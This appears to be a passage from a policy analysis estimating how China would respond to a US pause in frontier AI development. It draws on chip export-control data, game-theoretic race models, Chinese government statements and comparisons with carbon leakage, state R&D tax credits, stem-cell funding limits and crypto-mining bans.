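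Renting chips abroad was easier because, until November 2026, the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. Smuggled and rented chips together make up about 52% of ChinaTalk's total. The controls therefore constrained Chinese developers much less than their wording suggests, and the evidence from 2022 to 2026 reflects only a partial shortage.

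The November rule should make renting harder. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, and for most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Foreign data centres must also identify their Chinese customers, according to ABC News's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

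The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. That is at least $11 billion a quarter, more than four times the licensed sales to China. Some of the lost sales would have served non-Chinese customers, but the forecast suggests that foreign data centres had become a much bigger source of computing power for China than legal imports. The rule took effect on 19 November, so nobody can yet measure how well it works.

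### How much Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output usually compare it with Nvidia's. An analysis of the two companies' product plans, cited by Anthropic, projected that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow while that percentage fell. For example, if Nvidia's output tripled in a year and Huawei's grew by 50%, the percentage would halve.

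The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If that total again grows 3.3-fold in 2026, and Nvidia supplies 60% of the addition (an assumption), Huawei would add roughly 1.1 million, or 4% of Nvidia's amount. That would raise China's total by nearly 40%, while the world's total more than tripled.

Two bottlenecks make it hard for Huawei to go faster. Chinese factories lack the extreme ultraviolet light machines needed to print circuits for the most advanced chips, and they can't yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in 2025, but Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's official exports.

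DeepSeek has since provided some evidence that Huawei's chips are good enough to serve users. On 1 December 2026 it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handle a large volume of the model's user traffic. The median user waits 277 milliseconds for the first word, and the model then produces about 138 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

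DeepSeek's most striking figure is that each chip takes in about 930,000 tokens a second, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of them. Excluding those, each chip takes in about 26,000 tokens a second. All these figures describe running a finished model, which is easier than training one.

Serving users on Huawei chips can still speed up research, because it frees Nvidia chips for training. If a laboratory uses half its Nvidia chips to serve customers, and additional Huawei chips take over half of that work, its research compute rises by 50%. With a research elasticity of one half, its research then runs about 22% faster. Huawei's chip output is again the limit. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", though they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

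### How Chinese firms responded

Economists have tried to estimate how much of this change the controls caused. They usually compare products or firms that a control covered with similar ones that it did not, before and after it took effect. This works only if the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the control.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), the best study of the chip rules themselves, measures their effect on trade. It uses monthly exports of 32 categories of semiconductor products from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It compares exports that fell under four rounds of US controls with exports of other products or to other destinations. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. That is a small drop for a ban, probably because customs categories mix AI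 chips with ordinary chips that the rules don't restrict.

Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year, with those from the European Union up 139% and those from Japan up 65%. The increase became visible after about eight months and lasted. Other countries' chip exports to China also rose at first, but the change turned negative after a similar time. China could therefore replace American machines much more easily than American chips, although some of the buying may have been stockpiling ahead of tighter rules.

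Studies of individual firms mostly use the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no clear effect on solvency, but the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so any that collapsed quickly are missing.

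Smaller firms could still do more research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listing raised Chinese manufacturers' R&D intensity by 16.6% in the following year, partly through government subsidies. If intensity means R&D as a share of sales, as it usually does, this rise alone doesn't show that firms did more research, because intensity can rise while R&D spending falls. Albertson and colleagues found that revenue fell by 35% in the first year, and a firm with both changes would spend about 24% less on R&D. The two samples differ, so this is only an illustration, but total R&D spending would be a better measure of the response.

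The evidence on patents seems to conflict. The most careful study of a product ban, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a 2007 US rule on goods with possible military uses. Officials drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported products on the final list with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

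Affected firms' imports of the controlled products fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries combined, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost US imports. The firms' R&D spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, and the response grew over several years. Their Chinese suppliers applied for 361% more patents related to the controlled products. But the chance that a supplier filed any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points, so the 361% increase probably reflects a low starting point.

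By contrast, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that firms on the Entity List applied for 9.9% fewer patents than similar firms in the same industry, or 14% fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms in fields that supplied technology to the affected fields patented slightly more. A plausible explanation for the difference between the two studies is that firms invent more when they lose a product they used to buy, and less when they lose contact with people they learned from.

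The data in both patent studies ends before or around the start of the October 2022 chip rules. Most of the products covered by the 2007 rule were also easier to replace than a leading AI chip, and a patent application does not show that the applicant can build a working factory.

Chinese developers may also have found ways to do more with fewer chips. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese researchers gave more attention to compression and other methods that save computing power after the 2022 controls. Chinese programmers also copied open-source AI projects more often around the major US policy announcements, by an average of 0.143 more copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 more for Americans. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip rule, which gave programmers everywhere a reason to take up AI. Comparing the two countries removes only some of that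 effect, and the study shows only an association.

### Did the controls hold China back or build up its industry?

Anthropic argues that the controls have held China back. It cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who name the shortage of chips as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the impact of supplying restricted US chips to China "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with these laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls, but Chinese executives have little reason to exaggerate their own weakness. Epoch AI also finds that China's share of the world's leading AI chips has fallen. That share might have fallen anyway because American companies were spending so much on data centres, so the decline doesn't show how much the controls contributed.

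The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, accepts that the controls limit China's access to advanced technology in the short term. But CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that they have also made China's drive to produce its own chips more urgent and unified. The surge in equipment imports and the response to the 2007 rule support this. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, but CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes this as the third round of such investment in a decade. The earlier rounds began years before the chip controls, so the controls can explain at most part of the money.

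These two accounts mostly concern different periods. For 2022 to 2026, the data on chips favour the view that controls held back capacity, although nobody has isolated by how much. The data on machines and patents suggest faster growth later, perhaps from 2028 onwards, but they measure preparation rather than output. The projections for Huawei in 2027 show no sign of China closing the gap by then. The shortage therefore deserves much more weight for a capability that is a year or two away, but a domestic industry that the controls helped to build could matter more for one that is five years away.

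### What the evidence can say about a slowdown

Unlike a slowdown, which holds back the leader, export controls restrict the follower's access to chips. The evidence therefore helps estimate how fast China's chip supply can grow, which depends on factories, machines and smuggling routes. It is much less useful for predicting whether China would choose to speed up.

The firms in the 2007 study spent more on R&D because they had lost a supplier. An American slowdown would not give Chinese laboratories that reason to spend more, though they might have others, such as a chance to take the lead. American laboratories also kept advancing throughout the period of the chip rules, so nobody has yet seen how Chinese laboratories behave when the leader stops advancing.

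The 49% rise in R&D, for example, measures a response to a different event and built up over years, so it would be a mistake to put it straight into a leakage estimate. If the follower's research compute rose by 49% in the worked example, with an elasticity of one half, the follower would arrive before the end of month 15 and frontier leakage would be 77% instead of 50%.

A slowdown could even increase the supply of chips to other buyers. If American laboratories bought fewer, Nvidia would have more to sell elsewhere and rental prices would fall. Export controls would still block direct sales to China, but chips would be easier for smugglers and foreign data centres to get. Evidence from years when chips were scarce everywhere may therefore understate how quickly China could add them during an American pause.

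The finding about American collaborators is the closest to the case where a follower has less to learn from the leader. It shows that Chinese firms can become less productive when they lose access to American knowledge. But working with an American inventor is very different from training on an American model's answers, and there is no way to convert a 9.9% fall in patents into months of AI progress.

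### Adding substitution to a leakage estimate

The controls do help estimate one number, the substitution rate, which is the share of lost computing power that a follower replaces from other sources before the pause ends. Suppose the November rule cut off all the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, about 1.02 million H100 equivalents, and the United States then paused for 12 months. The table applies this scenario to the worked example, assuming all of the follower's progress comes from its own research and the elasticity is one half.

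| Share of lost compute replaced | Compute left, in H100 equivalents | Research speed | Follower arrives | Frontier leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.82 million | 80% of normal | Month 22.5 | 13% |
| 30% | 2.13 million | 87% | Month 20.8 | 27% |
| 60% | 2.43 million | 93% | Month 19.5 | 38% |
| 100% | 2.84 million | 100% | Month 18 | 50% |

If half of the follower's progress came from copying and continued at its old pace, leakage in the top row would be 33% instead of 13%.

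Whether the rule is part of the slowdown or would have existed anyway affects effort leakage but not frontier leakage. If the government introduced the rule together with the pause, the follower's slower research would count as negative effort leakage. That slower research would not count for a pause that began in 2027, because the rule is already in force.

No study has measured the substitution rate for AI chips over a single year. Huawei already sells everything it can make, and other countries' chip exports to China fell after the earlier controls, so new production would probably replace little of the loss within 12 months. Even with no substitution, the follower reaches the milestone before the end of month 23. Factories that open in 2028 or later would therefore matter only for more distant milestones.

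The quickest substitute is the stock of chips in Hong Kong. If it contains 600,000 H200s, letting them into the mainland would replace about 59% of the lost computing power without any new factories and raise frontier leakage from 13% to about 38%. The US government would struggle to take back chips already in Hong Kong, so the decision to let them in would mostly be up to the Chinese government.

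## Judging whether a rival will race, hold its pace or slow down

Counting chips gives an upper limit on how fast China could respond to an American slowdown, but it can't predict what its leaders would choose to do. Game theory helps with part of that question by showing what a rational rival with given aims and fears would do. China's statements and conduct since September 2026 offer some clues about its aims and fears.

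### When restraint makes racing more attractive

A leader's pause gives a rival reason both to speed up and to slow down. Extra effort becomes more likely to win the race but also more dangerous, because the rival will soon be working at the frontier, where a mistake could be catastrophic for everyone, including itself.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the rival and a crash programme costs it 5. If the leader keeps going, the programme raises the rival's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 1 point. If the leader pauses, these increases are 30 points and 10 points. The table shows the rival's average net gain from the programme.

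| Rival's loss from a catastrophe | Gain if the leader keeps going | Gain if the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 15 |
| 200 | 3 | 5 |
| 300 | 2 | −5 |

A rival in the top row has much more reason to race once the leader pauses, while one in the bottom row would run the programme against a racing leader but drop it if the leader paused. The two rivals could have identical chips and researchers and differ only in how much they fear a catastrophe.

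If the rival depends on copying the leader's models, a crash programme also achieves less after the leader pauses, because there are no new models to copy. Suppose the programme then adds only 10 points to the chance of winning and 3.3 points to the chance of a catastrophe. The rival in the top row would gain 1.7 from it, compared with 4 if the leader kept going. So a pause could give a rival less reason to race even if it isn't especially afraid of AI.

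### A race against a rising safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop AI, and each can change its speed at any moment. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm passes a safety threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The threshold rises over time, but more slowly than the capability of a firm working at full speed.

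The result depends on how dangerous a race would be. Let λ be the constant hazard that would harm the firms as much as the changing hazard of a race that starts at the threshold. Let g be the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of a firm's full speed. α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit.

| Effective hazard, λ | Which strategies are stable |
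|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

A pair of strategies is stable if neither firm could gain by changing only its own. When the hazard is low, a firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, even a leader whose rival never stops racing would gain by slowing to the pace of safety for a while. In between, each firm does best to race if it expects the other to race, and to hold back if it expects the other to hold back once they are level.

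"Pacing" here means that the firm behind races until it catches up, and then both firms hold back if they are not too far above the threshold. The firm ahead may wait for its rival right away or after racing a little further.

The follower therefore runs at full speed whether the leader races or waits. It cannot speed up in response to a pause, so effort leakage is zero until it catches up. The leader does risk losing its lead, and whether the pause was worthwhile depends on what the follower does after catching up.

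In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, they choose values that put the effective hazard at 0.9, between the limits of 0.5 and 1, so racing and pacing are both stable. The leader starts at the safety threshold, slightly ahead. If it keeps racing, its payoff is 0.3448, measured against its starting profit. If it slows to the pace of safety until the follower draws level, and both then race, it gets 0.3396, or 1.5% less. If both hold back instead, the same formulas give about 0.370, or 7% more than racing. A leader unsure of the follower's intentions would therefore gain on average from slowing if it thought the follower had more than about a 17% chance of holding back.

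Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In this example, if safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, both limits would halve. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, either can sprint unobserved and build a lead before the other reacts. In the middle range, firms can then sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. This is a problem between countries, which cannot easily inspect each other's internal models.

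Several of these results follow from assumptions that fit China badly. Development costs nothing in the model, so a follower has no reason to hold back effort and has none in reserve, whereas China could move chips from other uses to research. The follower in the model also learns nothing from the leader, so a pause by the leader cannot slow it down. The firms care only about lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that players who also counted the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain, which should apply to governments. They think their results might extend to the United States and China, but they built the model for companies.

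### Four outcomes for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model states directly. Each of two states chooses once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, which is ruinous for both. A winner that paused has no such risk. There are four possible outcomes:

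- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Trust:** each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The first two findings were already known. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of how rivalry could lead AI developers to skimp on safety, and how knowing more about each other's progress could make this worse. Roussel and colleagues get the other two findings by treating the choice as all-or-nothing and allowing a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race.

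Their formulas give how large a catastrophe would have to be for each outcome to appear. The table expresses that size as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. It covers the case where the winner takes everything and both states know fairly well what superintelligence requires.

| Leader's odds if both make the same choice | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | Below 1.6 | Trust, 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
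| 73% | Below 2.8 | Trust, 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Subversion, 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In the bottom row, if a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, the leader does better by pausing even though it knows the laggard will race, because its own racing would add more danger than advantage. The laggard does slightly better by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

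Opponents of acting alone fear this outcome, yet the leader's pause still makes both countries safer. A catastrophe can happen only if the laggard wins, so its probability is 15% of 38%, or about 6%, compared with 15% if both had raced. However, the pause lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%.

Subversion also requires a clear lead. Under the same assumptions, it occurs only if the leader's odds are above about 79%. In a closer contest, a danger great enough to make the leader pause while the laggard races would make the laggard pause too.

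The laggard is more willing to pause if the leader pauses. In the bottom row, a laggard facing a racing leader pauses only if a catastrophe is more than 16 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader pauses, that threshold falls to 3.6 times. A racing leader will probably win and create its 15% risk whether or not the laggard pauses, so pausing prevents little. If the leader has paused, a laggard that races would create most of the danger itself.

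These results depend heavily on what "pause" means. A leader that pauses in this model still wins 62% of the time against a racing laggard, so the pause could be a short halt for safety work but not a long stop. Neither state can change its decision later, and the race ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues list these simplifications, along with the limit to two players, and expect more players would leave less room for a moratorium. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but this does not affect the algebra.

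They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, American opinion polls and new safety institutes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the West. If China is the laggard, its response depends on what leaders in Beijing fear, which American polls don't measure.

### China's response to the September calls

Within two days, the Chinese government rejected Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (ABC News (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run *Global Times* quoted telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium'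 is not real conflict*).

But Amodei had asked for more than a slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay also urged Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. Even a Chinese government that was privately willing to slow down would have objected to that package, so Beijing's refusal is weak evidence of how it would react to an American pause that came with no new demands.

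Beijing seems to take some of the dangers seriously. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, the minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime's security (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. According to Enikos' *Κίνα* (2026), a Greek news report, China also published a new framework for governing AI safety while refusing to slow down. A government that fears for its own survival has a reason to restrain AI even without foreign pressure. But it could equally respond with censorship and tighter control of companies, which wouldn't necessarily slow research.

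Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit the two countries to exchanging views, next in November, but not to limiting development. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Talks like these would make a later agreement easier, but they require so little that a country planning to race would probably join them too.

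China's investment plans suggest that it will continue developing AI. Its five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for breakthroughs in core AI technologies and for the use of AI throughout the economy. *News Analysis* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, valued the core AI industry in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion), up 40% from the year before. That growth came before the September calls, so it belongs in the forecast of what China would do anyway.

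Some Chinese companies have slowed, though not by choice. In November, Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expected slower growth in cloud computing until 2028. An analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed American chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). These delays are evidence of China's capabilities, but very weak evidence of its intentions.

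All of this was a reaction to American talk of a slowdown. The US government had not ordered one, and the companies had taken only small steps, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next.

### Should the United States wait for China?

Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei says the United States should pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Amodei put the chance of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try". The best argument for his position is that a country that pauses first gives up part of its lead before getting anything in return, whereas one that makes a conditional offer loses almost nothing if the other side refuses.

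Amodei thinks the more realistic path is a slowdown, rather than a pause or full speed, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). In his view, democracies would constrain China through security and export controls, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. But the controls could make China less willing to limit itself. Beijing already sees them as an attempt to hold it back, and if its leaders conclude that the United States wants permanent superiority, they may fear falling behind more than they fear AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage Amodei wants.

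Many US officials reject a moratorium altogether. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If they are right that the winner takes everything, losing would be very damaging and perhaps impossible to reverse.

The model by Roussel and colleagues helps identify when this argument works. In a level race against a rival that is certain to keep racing, pausing makes sense only if a catastrophe would be about nine times as bad as winning would be good. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, the figure falls to 1.4. Trump says America is ahead, and if he is right, the case for never pausing is weaker than in a close race. Officials who consider loss of control far-fetched would reject the model's 15% risk, in which case the disagreement is mainly about the danger of AI, not about China. Johnson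 and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also make their claims without considering how long the moratorium would last.

The AI Futures Project makes the best case for pausing first. A US pause would leave Chinese developers with less to copy or steal, and China might follow because it also wants AI to be safe. If China raced instead, the United States could resume before losing its lead. This threat could discourage racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's results, both firms hold back because each knows that the other will race permanently if it starts racing.

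In August, the group's members disagreed about whether to start slowing down aggressively right away. By December its position was firmer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiating. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

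This plan depends on noticing Chinese progress in time, which is becoming harder if Chinese laboratories are keeping more of their best models private. American politicians would also have to agree to restart on ambiguous evidence. The group does not think acting alone would be enough. In an example from August, it supposed that careful American regulation could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows.

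Amodei and Lifland both want China to join, but they disagree about who should move first. Lifland's order is better if Beijing doubts American sincerity and would match a real pause, while Amodei's is better if Beijing would use the extra time and offer nothing in return. China's statements since September are consistent with both.

### Turning the evidence into probabilities

A forecast needs a precise scenario. Suppose the US government stops frontier development at all American laboratories for 12 months, keeps its export controls and lets China verify the pause. "Speeding up" could then mean that China puts at least 10% more compute and staff into frontier research than it otherwise would have. "Slowing" could mean that it chooses to put in at least 10% less. Anything in between would count as holding its pace.

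These definitions cover effort only. China might hold its effort steady and still progress more slowly because it has less to copy. The formula for catch-up time already includes that effect, so adding it to the probability of slowing would count it twice.

A reasonable starting point is a 60% chance that China holds its pace, since it has long-term plans and few spare chips. Speeding up might get 30%, because a pause would offer a rare opportunity to take the lead, and slowing down might get 10%. An analyst can then estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if China were the kind of rival that speeds up, holds its pace or slows down. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihoods, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the updated probabilities.

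| | Speeds up | Holds its pace | Slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Chance it would denounce the September call | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Chance it would agree to a dialogue on AI risks | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Updated probability | 27% | 62% | 11% |

All the inputs are judgments, and other analysts will choose different ones. But the probabilities barely change, because all three kinds of rival would probably have denounced the call and joined the talks. If chip controls caused Tencent's delay, it would be equally likely for all three kinds of rival and so wouldn't change the probabilities at all.

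Actions that require a sacrifice would be much more informative. Suppose the chance that Beijing would order its leading laboratories to limit the size of their training runs is 1% if it is going to speed up, 3% if it is going to hold its pace and 40% if it is going to slow down. If Beijing gave that order, the probability that it would slow down would rise from 11% to about 68%. Evidence for speeding up could include merging the laboratories into one project, taking chips away from paying customers, or suddenly letting in the Nvidia chips that Beijing has held up in Hong Kong.

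In the worked example, the leader pauses for 12 months and finishes at month 24. The follower arrives at month 16 if it speeds up, month 18 if it holds its pace, and month 24 if it slows down, assuming that slowing means a six-month pause. The world's delay is then 4, 6 or 12 months, and the average, weighted by the updated probabilities, is about 6.1 months.

Someone persuaded by the US officials might put the chances at 70% that China speeds up, 28% that it holds its pace and 2% that it slows down, which gives an expected delay of 4.7 months. Someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project might use 20%, 50% and 30%, which gives 7.4 months. Moving ten percentage points from holding to speeding up shortens the expected delay by 0.2 months, while moving them from holding to slowing lengthens it by 0.6. The expected delay therefore depends more on whether China would join the slowdown than on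 whether it would race.

In this example, China reaches the milestone first even if it only holds its pace, because it finishes at month 18 and the paused leader finishes at month 24. Anyone whose main fear is China getting there first should object to a pause of this length, whether or not they expect China to speed up. They would have less reason to object to a three-month pause, because the leader would then finish at month 15, while China would finish at month 16 even if it sped up.

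If a pause lasts long enough for China to catch up, the estimate needs a second set of probabilities for whether China then races, holds its pace or slows down. China would have nobody left to copy and would be the first to face the dangers of the frontier, but it could also take the lead. Even if it had held its pace for a year, it might choose differently at that point.

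## Comparing with unilateral restraints outside AI

No leading country has paused frontier AI development, so forecasts of China's response rest largely on judgment. In other fields, individual places have changed their policies alone while their rivals remained free to respond. Researchers have studied four such cases in useful detail: carbon pricing, research tax credits in US states, limits on stem-cell research, and China's ban on cryptocurrency mining.

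People may pick the comparison that gives the answer they already favour. To guard against this, an analyst should decide which features they expect to raise or lower leakage, then score the planned AI slowdown on those features, before looking at how the cases turned out.

Four features seem most important for leakage. Leakage should be higher if chips, money and people can move quickly, and if many rivals could take over the work. It should be lower if followers advance by copying the leader. If governments treat the field as a security matter, leakage could rise, because they might fund rival programmes that no investor would, or fall, because they might stop technology from crossing their borders.

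### Carbon leakage in models and in data

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes in which governments cap emissions and companies trade permits. Across 25 studies that simulated a carbon price in part of an economy and calculated how emissions changed elsewhere, leakage ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites an early estimate of 10.5% from a simulation of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions.

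Studies of observed data find smaller effects. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies and found that trading schemes raised imports or similar measures of trade by about 3% (95% confidence interval −3% to 9%). The effect on investment was much clearer. Companies covered by schemes in China, France and Germany invested more in places without such a scheme.

The 3% is a change in trade, whereas leakage is a share of the domestic emissions cut. Suppose a carbon price cuts a country's own emissions by 10 million tonnes, and producing its imports emits 50 million tonnes abroad. A 3% rise in imports adds 1.5 million tonnes abroad, so leakage is 15%. At the top of the confidence interval, it would be 45%. Leakage could therefore be higher than the average simulation predicts even when the trade effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

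The two kinds of study also examine different things. Most of the trade studies cover years when the European Union gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so companies had less reason to move than in a simulation with a full carbon price. Simulations can also include economy-wide effects that studies of individual firms miss, such as cheaper fuel encouraging other countries to burn more. But many simulations assume that capital can't move, which rules out the investment shift seen in the observed data. Caron (2022) compared the two kinds of evidence and wrote that no clear conclusion about the size of leakage had emerged.

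World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* reports that carbon taxes cut emissions inside a country from about three years after they began, but had no clear effect on the emissions from producing what the country consumed. This suggests leakage, but the evidence is again indirect because the researchers did not measure the effect on other countries' emissions.

Even the sign of leakage is uncertain. *Economic and environmental effects of unilateral climate actions* (2014) found that simulated leakage can be positive or negative, depending on assumptions about how easily buyers and producers switch between goods. Negative leakage has occurred in Japan, where companies covered by the Tokyo and Saitama schemes also cut emissions at sites the schemes did not cover.

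Carbon leakage falls as more of the world takes part. In the simulations that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of global emissions lowered leakage by about 4.7 percentage points. Leakage can be much higher when a small country acts alone. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimated a rate of about 70% for a Danish carbon tax and attributed this to EU climate policies. Under a fixed EU cap, for example, permits that Danish plants no longer need can go to plants elsewhere. Similarly, when chips are scarce and an AI company returns the ones it rents, other developers are waiting to use them.

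### Research tax credits in US states

By 2006, 32 US states offered companies tax credits for research and development (R&D). Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, asked whether the research a state gained came from other states. The study covers company-funded R&D from 1981 to 2004. It relates each state's R&D to the after-tax cost of research there and the average cost in other states, allowing for permanent differences between states.

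In the long run, a 1% fall in a state's own research cost raised its R&D by about 2.5%, while a 1% fall in other states' costs lowered it by about 2.75%. If the states are the same size, dividing the second figure by the first gives a leakage rate of about 110%. Wilson concluded that nearly all of a state's gain was drawn from other states.

That figure is uncertain. The standard error of the combined effect implies a 95% range for leakage of about 85–135% when the study controls for national economic conditions using a time trend and national GDP. Another version of the study gives every year its own effect, which better accounts for events that hit all states at once. The same calculation then gives a range from 16% to about 270%. Research clearly moved between states in both versions, but the study is weak evidence that leakage was exactly 100%.

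Wilson's estimates also imply that research relocates quickly. About 60% of the long-run change happened in the first year and 84% by the end of the second.

Applying these results to a slowdown assumes that restrictions drive research away as readily as tax credits attract it. The research also moved within one country, where a company could often keep its staff and legal arrangements. Wilson left open how easily research moves between countries.

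### Limits on stem-cell research from 2001

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed, but could still study new ones with private or state money.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tracked papers that cited 16 core articles in the field and compared American with foreign output before and after the policy. It used research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, to estimate what would have happened without the policy. That field also took off in the United States in 1998, and the policy did not affect it.

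American stem-cell output fell by 59% relative to foreign output in 2002–03. The average gap shrank to 29% in 2004–07, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable. Researchers at the top 25 universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they could raise private money. Harvard, for instance, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 it had about $50 million in donor support. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell behind only in 2001.

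The 59% is a change in the ratio of American to foreign output, and very different leakage rates could produce it. Suppose each side would have produced 100 papers without the policy.

| American papers | Foreign papers | World total | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 100 | 141 | 0% |
| 58 | 142 | 200 | 100% |
| 33 | 80 | 113 | −30% |

American output is about 59% lower relative to foreign output in every row. Furman and colleagues' regression gives some evidence about which row is closest to what happened. Apart from the American shortfall, it showed no detectable change in stem-cell output relative to output in RNA interference. This is evidence against a large foreign surge, but the estimate is too imprecise to give a leakage rate.

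The case is better evidence of how a restriction can weaken at home. Researchers found other funding and foreign partners, and relative output had largely recovered while the policy was still in force. A government that stopped funding AI research but let private companies continue should expect even less effect, because private money already pays for most frontier development.

### China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

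Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles, and the winner earns new bitcoins for adding transactions to a shared record. In May 2021, China announced a crackdown on mining. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses miners' internet addresses to estimate their locations, estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, the month before the announcement.

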